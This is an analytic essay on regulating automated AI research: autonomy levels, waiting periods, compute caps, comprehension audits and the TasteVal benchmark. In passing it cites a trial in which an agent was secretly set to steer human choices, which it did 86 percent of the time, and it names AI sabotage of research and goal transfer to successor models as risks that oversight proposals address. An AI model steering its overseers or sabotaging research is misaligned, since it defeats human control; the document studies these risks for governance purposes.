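The most common objection to the autonomy version is that autonomy rises gradually. Anthropic describes its progress in stages, from people writing everything by hand, through chatbots that produced snippets and agents that edited whole files, to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. A final stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, is still in the future. Judgment also seems to be improving by degrees. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models, which saw only the work up to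 that point, what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent by April 2026. Because the sample consists of human mistakes, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, but the trend suggests that any shift of decision-making to AI would be gradual.

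Autonomy is also rising in ordinary software work. Willison (2026) describes Dan Shapiro's ladder for AI-assisted programming in general, which closely resembles the scale for AI research. It runs from level 0, "spicy autocomplete", through the junior developer and the engineering team to level 5, the "dark software factory". Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The trend extends beyond programming. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts as agents spread. If most office work reaches AL4, an AL4 rating will be of little use in identifying AI research.

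The second point is more serious, and the reply has to be that autonomy only works together with subject matter. The gradual rise is less serious because lawmakers already set thresholds for things that change gradually, as when they require headlights at dusk, and some thresholds are better justified than others. By Anthropic's August figures, a threshold at AL3 would cover more than 90 percent of its AI research, one at AL4 would cover 26 percent, and one at AL5 would cover none. Someone who worries mainly about the speed of progress has reason to prefer AL3, since assistance seems to produce most of the speedup. Someone who worries about losing control would probably choose AL4 or the closed loop. Anyone drafting a bill to ban self-improving AI faces the same choice.

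The choice is harder because the share of research that a threshold covers can change quickly. In February, an AL4 threshold would have covered less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research, and lawmakers might reasonably have thought of it as a rule for rare cases. Six months later, it would have covered a quarter. That growth is fine if the rule is meant to cover more research as automation advances, but a licensing office that expected a handful of applications would receive far more than it planned for.

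*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capabilities. This helps the case for a threshold, because a regulator could require more human direction without requiring a weaker model. For the same reason, a developer could choose a level just below the threshold.

### What an average can hide

The share of a company's research that AI leads can't show whether any closed loops exist. Suppose a developer runs 100 lines of research of equal size and reports that AI leads 26 percent of the work. AI might lead 26 percent of the tasks in every line while people choose all the experiments, in which case there are no closed loops. Or it might lead every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74, in which case there are 26 closed loops.

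*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* asks for levels by task category and for a flag on any line of research that AI leads throughout, because the category levels can rule out closed loops but can't always reveal them. If people choose every experiment, the figure for that category is zero and no loop has closed. But if AI leads 26 percent of every category, that work could be spread evenly across projects or concentrated in closed loops, and only the flag would show which.

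The flag also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide where one line of research ends and another begins. A developer could define its lines so broadly that each includes at least one task that a person leads. Auditors could ask for the underlying records and draw the lines themselves, but companies have so far set the terms of that access. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing went to safety work was dropped partway through.

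### Approval in name only

At AL4 a person approves the output, and at AL5 there is little or no human involvement. A company that wanted to stay below an AL5 threshold could have someone click "approve" on everything. This could also happen without any intent to evade the rule, because sincere reviewers will skim when agents produce so much. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, and that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

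There is also some evidence that people tend to approve what agents suggest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an Anthropic trial in which, 86 percent of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. A person who accepts every recommendation might appear to be "making the calls", so work that AI really leads could be rated too low, at AL3.

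The report proposes testing the approvals. A company would slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and report how many its staff rejected. Airport security officials already test screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray displays. This is better than counting how often people overrule agents, because a low count could just mean that the agents' proposals are good, whereas anyone who approves a planted proposal has missed a known flaw. The main weakness is that reviewers tend to be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how careful they usually are.

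Careful approval would also be slow. Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so the company has a strong incentive to make approvals quicker or remove them. People who want to slow down AI development might welcome the delay, but a company competing with others will not.

Another option is to limit what agents can do without approval, for instance by capping the computing power they can use for experiments of their own choosing. An agent with a low enough limit can't start a large pretraining run, even if its supervisor is inattentive. A company could split one large project into many small ones, but an auditor can add up computing bills more easily than judge whether a manager thought carefully before approving the work.

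## The view that a rule should name the developer, not the activity

An auditor can add up computing bills only at a company that has to show them, so even a cap on agents' spending needs a list of the companies it covers. Some people would base the whole rule on that list. The rule would limit what a few frontier developers do with their own models, and everyone else could use AI for anything, including AI research.

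Under such a rule, nobody has to work out whether a stranger's request is AI research. The rule doesn't apply to the bank with the slow data loader or to the millions of programmers who use Claude Code. Financial supervisors do something similar when they require extra capital from the thirty or so banks whose collapse could bring down others, without making a village credit union prove that it isn't one of them.

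The companies also hold records that outsiders lack, such as which engineer asked for a faster loader and which training run uses the result. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to such information as its internal risk-assessment teams have.

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect them to do the same with the most advanced future systems. But in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the American and European rules of 2025 mostly concern systems offered to outside users. One gap they identify is ambiguous wording about scope, which could let internal systems escape oversight.

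### A clock instead of a line

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei regards self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from things AI companies have done for years, such as having models write code that filters data, to the full recursive version. The law would separate the two with a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period.

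BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

The 14-day wait is short, and research continues during it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, made a rough estimate of the total delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during each wait, which gives a delay of 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only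 126 days*, estimated 37 days, using a forecasting model in which researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

The forecasting model belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Eli Lifland, who got similar results, is a member of the group, so the agreement is not an independent check. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", and a company that improves its models in many small steps would have to decide which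 steps trigger a new wait.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a much longer lag. It suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, so a developer working in December could use only models from March or before. The lag would slow progress and also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to the next model. A variant, the freeze, limits how capable an AI research assistant may be, whatever its age.

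Another option is to limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap capabilities research (research that makes models more capable) at 15 percent of a company's computing, and roughly estimate that this would gain a year if it began in January 2027. Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because the cap works immediately and the lag matters more later.

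### Rules about rivals and rules about staff

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, has proposed the reverse of Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5. He would bar the leading company from using its top model to work on frontier AI and let others use it. This would probably shrink the leader's advantage more than it slowed the field, since the followers would have a better research assistant than the leader could use. The proposal therefore suits people who fear that one company will pull away. But someone would have to determine which company is leading, and the answer can depend on the test and change with the next release.

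*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a related but milder rule, under which a developer that uses a model internally must also serve it to researchers at rival companies. Rivals want such access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The duty would begin with any internal use, so rule-writers would not have to define AI research, which is an unusual advantage. But the rule could also speed up all developers at once.

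Other proposals would check whether people are still in charge, rather than limit the pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, would allow automation only as far as the responsible staff can follow the work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and questions the people accountable for it, as in a thesis defence. They may not use AI during the questioning. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out, and have a good grasp of the findings. They need not explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, work on that piece stops, as does any release that depends on it, until they pass. A unit that keeps failing loses its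 permission to release anything.

With the data loader, the auditor might ask why reading several files at once doesn't change the order of the records. The audit is meant to catch an engineer who clicked "approve" without looking and so can't answer. It seems fine if an engineer can answer because an agent explained it the night before.

There is better evidence that such audits are needed than that they would work. Bodkin and colleagues found that the volume of code in leading open-source AI projects has risen while people write fewer review comments per line. Nobody has yet shown that oral examinations reverse this. The examinations would also do little about concerns over speed, because a team that understands its faster loader will pass and still get a quarter more training out of the same chips.

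RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a perspective on automated AI research in October 2026 that ties oversight to autonomy and access. If a rule names the companies it covers, it no longer needs autonomy as a test to distinguish a bank from an AI developer, so it can use that test to separate closely supervised work from the rest.

The proposals differ a good deal in what they leave for an auditor to judge.

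| Proposal | What the developer must do | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Keep each new frontier model off capabilities research for 14 days | Which research aims at better models, and which models advance the frontier |
| Nine-month lag | Use only older models for AI research | Which uses are AI research |
| Cap on computing | Spend at most 15 percent on capabilities research | Which jobs improve capabilities |
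| Howard's proposal | Keep the leader's top model off frontier AI | Who leads, and what frontier AI work is |
| Internal transparency | Offer rivals any model in internal use | Who counts as a rival's researcher |
| Comprehension audits | Explain sampled work unaided, or stop it | Whether an explanation is good enough |

### The same question inside the company

Four of these six rules still need a definition of AI research, or of the part of it that improves capabilities. The problem of separating that research from other work now arises inside the developer, where the same agents write product code, safety research and capabilities research, often in the same files.

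On the third day of Anthropic's wait, an engineer might want the new model to design practice tasks that will teach the next Claude to program, which is clearly off limits. A colleague might want it to make Claude Code respond faster for customers. That is product work, but Anthropic's researchers also use Claude Code all day. Someone on a safety team might want it to write a test that catches a model lying. The team that trains the next model would use the results to fix the problem, and a model that lies less is also a better model.

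Anthropic's pledge covers research "aimed at" improving future models, so such cases depend on purpose. Purpose is easier to establish inside a company than in a stranger's request, because there are project plans and managers to ask, but people often have two purposes. The wording also fits poorly with Amodei's examples. He puts code for filtering data at the unremarkable end of the spectrum, yet the pledge, read literally, covers filtering training data, since that has little point except to make the next model better.

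Anthropic uses a stricter test in its published computing figures, where it counts dual-purpose work as capabilities work. That is sensible for a measurement, because it stops a company from shrinking the figure by relabelling work. Applying the same test to the wait would keep the new model out of much safety research for two weeks. This would be odd, because part of the reason for slowing down is to give safety research time to catch up.

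People who have tried to define capabilities work agree that it is hard. Larsen and Dean count any computing that improves capabilities, even when it also helps safety. They think the exact wording matters little, provided that a company can't get large gains from work it has labelled as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities must slow AI progress, companies must not be able to escape the restriction by reframing their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a case. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but they want a narrower definition so that companies can spend the remaining computing on safety and on serving outside users. They would still rather count harmless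 work as capabilities work than the reverse, and they ignore anything that uses little computing.

That last choice may be fine for a cap on computing, but it works poorly for a lag, because an agent's suggestion about which experiment to run next uses almost no computing and could matter more than a thousand routine jobs.

Another option from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues avoids part of the problem. A company must spend a minimum share of its computing, for example 25 percent, on safety research. Auditors check that the company publishes all the code and results, with limited exceptions, rather than whether the research is really about safety. A company could still do capabilities research under that heading, but its competitors would get the results. The drawback is that any useful capabilities work that slips through reaches everyone. The option also doesn't help with product code,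 which companies have good reasons to keep private. For the regime they consider ideal, a ceiling on risk, the same group says auditors must be able to tell when AI is automating AI research.

The boundary also affects whether slowing down achieves anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that splits its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Fixing the shares before anyone knows how well the safety methods work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities, because the safety budget then speeds up the development it is meant to make safe. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the exception is plausible well outside the model.

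A rule could avoid defining research by banning every internal use of a new model during the wait. But a company has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and it may need the model's help to do safety work during that time. Any exemption for testing would then require a definition of testing.

### Why indoors is still easier

The best argument for this view may be that mistakes do less harm under a rule for named developers. A public filter's false positives affect ordinary programmers who have done nothing to deserve them. If an auditor wrongly counts a product team's jobs as capabilities research, a very rich company loses some computing time and can appeal. So a crude definition that leans toward including too much, like the one Westover and Sheffield prefer, is acceptable only in a rule for named developers.

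Auditors can also work by sampling. In the proposal on Dean and Larsen's website (2026), the company would log every job with its owner, code and data, and use AI and people to sort the jobs. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. A third party would then verify the disclosure. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen, so hiding a big one under a false label would be risky.

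The difficulty is that the company knows far more than its auditor and has much more to gain from a wrong label than a programmer at a bank does. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the attacks that worry them most. They estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a developer under a 15 percent cap could really be using 21 percent.

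A required delay on internal use is defined by dates rather than computing, but enforcing it still takes verified records of what the company's chips were doing, much as enforcing a cap on computing does. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips that nobody is watching.

### Who stays off the list

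The obvious objection is that a short list of developers would leave some out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta was probably still under half. That figure somewhat overstates how much the list would miss, since much of the remaining hardware presumably does routine work for ordinary customers, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers may hold a much larger share within a few years. But there is clearly enough computing elsewhere for serious research.

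Many of the pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued took few resources to develop, so a start-up with a good agent could find the next one. The usual reply is that a trick found on a small cluster advances the frontier only when someone applies it on a large one, and the companies with the largest clusters are mostly on the list. This reply works well against the worry that a start-up could secretly overtake everyone. It is weaker against outsourcing, because a listed company could buy the trick from the start-up or fund the start-up's research. Dean and Larsen worry about computing outside the audited company for much the same reason.

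Foreign developers are a harder case for an American law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement.

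Openly released models complicate a long lag. If the best downloadable model is six months behind the frontier, a nine-month lag could leave OpenAI's staff with a worse research assistant than a student has. Lawmakers could fix this by letting listed companies use any publicly available model, but then the effective lag could not exceed the gap between open models and the frontier.

A similar problem arises with customers. Anthropic's pledge binds only Anthropic, so if it released a new model on the tenth day, a rival's engineers could try to use it for frontier research while Anthropic's own staff had to wait. A uniform lag, which also delays release to customers, would prevent this but would keep the model from hospitals and banks too. Amodei's proposed law, as worded, restricts what the new model may be used for and does not apply only to the company that made it. That would close the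 gap, but the developer would still have to classify customers' requests to check what they were doing with the model.

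## Whether the tasks and skills of AI research differ from ordinary coding

Classifying requests would be easier if AI research involved different tasks from ordinary programming or required different abilities. An enforcer could then look in a company's records for tasks specific to AI research. If the abilities differ, a developer could in principle sell everyone a model that programs well but is poor at AI research, and restrict access to models that are better at it.

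### Sorting the tasks

The task list behind the automation levels, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, is modeled on O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. The O\*NET job closest to a frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first task is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes the work of the engineer at the bank equally well.

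Epoch AI therefore wrote a finer list of more than sixty tasks, based on a literature review and brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the list's six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. These categories follow the phases of research and do not show how closely a task resembles ordinary work, so the table below sorts some of Epoch AI's examples by that resemblance. Epoch AI did not do this sorting, which is based on short descriptions and has not been checked by a second rater.

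| Relation to ordinary coding | Examples from Epoch AI's list | Who else does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| The same work | Keep a large computing cluster healthy, keep a service running for its users, write a memo on the main results | Cloud providers, banks, most large websites |
| An ordinary skill applied to a special object | Watch a training run and fix problems as they appear, write the code for an experiment | Engineers who watch any long computing job, programmers who build prototypes |
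| No counterpart in ordinary coding | Decide which experiment to run next, decide whether to scale up a new training recipe | Scientists in other fields |

The size of each group depends on whether one counts categories or individual tasks. Three of Epoch AI's six categories (Decide, Design and Analyze) seem to consist mostly of work with no counterpart in coding. Counting individual tasks would probably exaggerate the share of such work, because Epoch AI divided tasks more finely where they needed judgment.

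An older, shorter list of research tasks shows a similar mix. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI and divided the core of their work into eight kinds of task. Debugging, making code run faster, and organising jobs across many chips look like ordinary software work. Writing prototypes and monitoring training runs apply ordinary skills to AI models. The remaining three are high-level planning, detailed planning of experiments, and analysis of results. These three take up a smaller share of working hours than their number suggests, since Owen notes that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time, though a project's productivity depends on it.

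Some tasks set AI research apart from coding, but not from other research. A chemist also decides which experiment to run next, and a chemical company decides which reaction to take from the laboratory to a pilot plant. A rule that covered "choosing experiments" would apply to both unless it also named AI as the subject. Even then, it would cover only a small part of the working day at a frontier developer, because the rest is engineering.

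Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble current research. For instance, agents may not need to write memos for each other. A rule based on a list of human tasks would need frequent revision.

Owen suggested measuring how much time researchers spend on each task. This would be better than any sorting of tasks by hand for showing how much of the work differs from ordinary coding. Such a study would now have to count agents' time as well as people's.

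### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviews record what people close to the work believed before agents took over most of the coding. All eight interviewees thought that automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and would largely leave forming hypotheses and analysing results to people. They cited reliability, open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty as the obstacles.

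They disagreed even about how much of the coding AI would automate. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest effects, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between.

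The optimists were right about coding, and sooner than they expected, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The shared prediction about hypotheses and analysis has been less accurate, at least on small problems with a clear score.

### Judgment without the coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested whether AI research takes different skills from ordinary coding. AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal measures the last two, and separates them from coding by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. The Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains no advantage from being good at programming.

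The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. The tasks include selecting pretraining data, pretraining a language model, and training a model to withstand hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task that is not in the benchmark, in which the model must select the best 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and five days overall.

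Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's score is its "compute multiplier", the chip time the expert needed to reach a certain result divided by the chip time the model needed, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2.

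Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the expert baseline. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by a human expert cost $9,123. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

Experimental taste seems to improve with general ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's multiplier against its score on an index of general capability, two straight lines, one for each period, fitted the points almost perfectly. They suspect that developers have not trained for experimental taste directly, and that it has improved as a by-product. If so, a developer can't easily sell a model that programs well but lacks experimental judgment. All the models in the trend were on general release,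 so a bank could probably already buy better experimental judgment than it could hire.

The fit doesn't prove that coding and research judgment are one skill, because separate things can grow together, as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies do. The relationship has also changed. Since December 2025, a given rise on the general index has come with a much larger gain in experimental taste than before. Some other abilities are improving slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict how 1,173 experiments would turn out, and found that models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate, they would not close 90 percent of it until 2030.

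There are also reasons to doubt that the main result carries over to a frontier developer. The tasks run on one chip and give a clear score within minutes, whereas real research often has neither a clear score nor quick answers. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to invent their own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also never had to work without a score, so comparing the models with them is unfair to the models.

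Progress is less dramatic than the multipliers suggest when measured by the quality of the best submission, regardless of how quickly the model found it. By this measure, progress has been steady since 2023, with a doubling about every 14.6 months. Models now reach a good answer much sooner than they used to, but their best answers are improving at the same rate as before.

The models also reach those answers mostly by recombining known methods. An AI labeller sorted 540 of their submissions by novelty and found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either. Of those, 20 percent were standard recipes, 72 percent combined published parts, and 8 percent changed one of the parts. The experts did have better habits for handling random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored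 any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is probably the part of research that matters most for a rule about who is in charge. Its result for the parts it does cover weakens any rule that relies on people staying in control because they are better at those parts. Apollo Research's category of "direction-setting" includes choosing which experiments to run, and companies will have a growing incentive to hand that choice over to AI.

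Testing the same Researcher and Coder on work outside AI would show whether AI research needs a separate skill. Someone could replace the eight tasks with problems from fields such as logistics or drug chemistry, again with expert baselines. If the models ranked in the same order and improved at the same rate, a rule would have no specifically AI-related ability to restrict.

### Success on delegated work

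In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed tasks its researchers gave them without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users.

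If AI research were simply harder for AI than ordinary coding, one would expect the opposite, because hardly anyone outside AI development monitors large training runs, whereas code that serves a model to users has a lot in common with the code behind any busy website. How repetitive a task is may matter more than how close it is to AI research. Owen's interviewees had already listed monitoring training runs among the easier work to automate, because it is often repetitive. They were less sure about performance engineering, which code for serving models often requires.

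A rule that covered whatever agents could finish alone would therefore apply to monitoring training runs before much else. That seems a poor choice, since watching for faults is some of the least worrying work in AI research.

Agents improved steadily on longer tasks, as they did on other measures. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They might have learned which jobs agents do well, which would raise the rates, or grown confident enough to hand over harder ones, which would lower them. The same problem affects the gap between 79 and 25 percent, because researchers may hand over only the simplest monitoring. Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks, which OpenAI already has,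 with each new model would remove this problem.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by Epoch AI's six phases and found that the agents did little high-level planning. This is the best evidence that the phases can be separated in practice. The finding also reflects what researchers choose to delegate, which may differ from what agents could do.

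OpenAI's interviews with staff suggest that agents are starting to contribute research ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Ordinary programmers also use Codex to fix websites.

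### Work without a score

TasteVal gives a model a target to improve and feedback on its progress, whereas someone writing a research paper has to work out what is worth saying and gets no score after each draft. A writer at Epoch AI thinks people should judge agents on realistic tasks much more often, partly because the benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks. The writer began with three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done.

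Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a similar test in which agents wrote whole papers, and both papers were clear rejections. This may be partly because they used Claude Opus 4.8, whose multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, a little below the experts' level.

Multipliers dropped when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which suggests the same thing, though four tasks are too few to be sure. Models may be very good at searching for improvements against a given measure but still weak when they have to come up with the measure themselves.

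Distinguishing tasks that can be scored from tasks that need judgment might be useful to a rule-writer, but it doesn't separate AI research from ordinary use. Much of the most valuable work on AI models consists of searching for whatever scores best on a measure, while a market analyst at an insurance company has to decide what is worth saying. Giving the same agents the questions behind unpublished papers in another field would show how specific their weakness is to AI research. If their work there were rejected just as clearly, that would suggest the models are worse than good researchers at open-ended work in general.

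### Where the companies set their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, treats AI self-improvement and cybersecurity as separate categories, each with a High and a Critical threshold. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI framework*, reported that the April 2025 version warns of AI that becomes "recursively self improving" and greatly accelerates AI research. Under that version, a model reaches High for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Critical amounts to full automation of the research.

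For cybersecurity, by contrast, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is clear whether an attack has succeeded, so a model can cross that threshold by trying many attacks and checking which ones work. The self-improvement threshold depends on how much a whole research staff gains, which in turn depends on people's ability to use the model, the supply of chips, and the judgment that OpenAI's staff still found lacking. A model can therefore be Critical for cybersecurity and still below High for self-improvement.

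Two descriptions of GPT-6 Astra at its launch illustrate the difference between engineering and research. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the model the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for, and an intern ranks well below a mid-career engineer. After extensive tests on practical tasks, Latent Space itself put the model in a new class of fully capable AI engineers. The newsletter usually uses "AI engineer" to mean someone who builds products on top of existing models, which is ordinary AI use. Both descriptions could be accurate because they concern different kinds of work.

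A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough idea of how near the High threshold might be. The median respondent, of 101, would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This implies that a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them, so the agents add the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague for each remaining person. That is some way short of one strong engineer each, but above the gain of 20 to 50 percent that one of Owen's interviewees had thought extremely optimistic. But the question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

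Anthropic's threshold does not compare AI with an engineer. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

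Neither company's threshold requires anyone to decide whether a particular task is AI research. OpenAI's measures how much its researchers gain and Anthropic's measures how fast its models improve, and faster data loaders count toward both. The thresholds are useful for deciding when a company needs stronger safeguards, but to decide which requests those safeguards should cover, the company would still need something like Epoch AI's list.

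Tests of the models alone may become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In 2024, five of Owen's eight interviewees thought it better to measure how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity than to test agents working alone. A developer could measure this by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their progress on engineering and on choosing experiments with that of teams still using the old model. Companies are usually reluctant to keep their best tool from their own staff, but Anthropic already does so during its 14-day wait. If it ended the wait at different times for different teams, it could run the comparison with little extra effort.

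## Whether automated research leaves a recognizable product

The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much research speeds up, which is hard to observe from outside. Enforcement would be easier if the research left a product that inspectors could examine, as uranium enrichment does. Automated AI research produces code, experiment results, training methods, efficiency gains, trained models and papers. An inspector would need to know whether each of these came from AI research and whether an AI did the work.

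### What the work leaves behind

One can rarely answer the first question by looking at the code. The bank and the frontier developer need the same patch to their data loaders, and a kernel looks much the same whatever it is used for. A file that defines the layers of a language model is more specific, but many such files are public, and students edit them for coursework.

Experiment results reveal more about where they came from. The log of a training run usually records how many chips it used, how much data it read and how the loss changed. A log from a run on ten thousand chips is very unlikely to have come from a bank. But researchers try most ideas on a small scale first, and a table comparing five settings on a handful of chips could come from either a bank or an AI lab.

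A training method is a set of instructions, such as which data to use and in what order. An expert who reads one can see that it concerns training a model, and perhaps that it only makes sense for a very large one. But the method may fit in a paragraph, and a company has good reason to keep it secret. An efficiency gain is even harder to inspect, because the only visible result is a shorter training run or a smaller bill, and cheaper chips would also reduce the bill.

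A trained model is the only product of AI research that an inspector can test directly. A very capable model is proof that somebody did AI research, but frontier developers are already known to do it. Testing doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the training recipe, and a faster data loader leaves no trace in the model.

Readers can tell a paper's subject from its text, but they learn that an AI did the research only if the authors disclose it. Novelty is weak evidence that an AI did the research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experimental judgment, neither the models nor the human experts submitted any component that was new to the literature. Companies also tend not to publish their most valuable methods.

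### How much of the code AI writes

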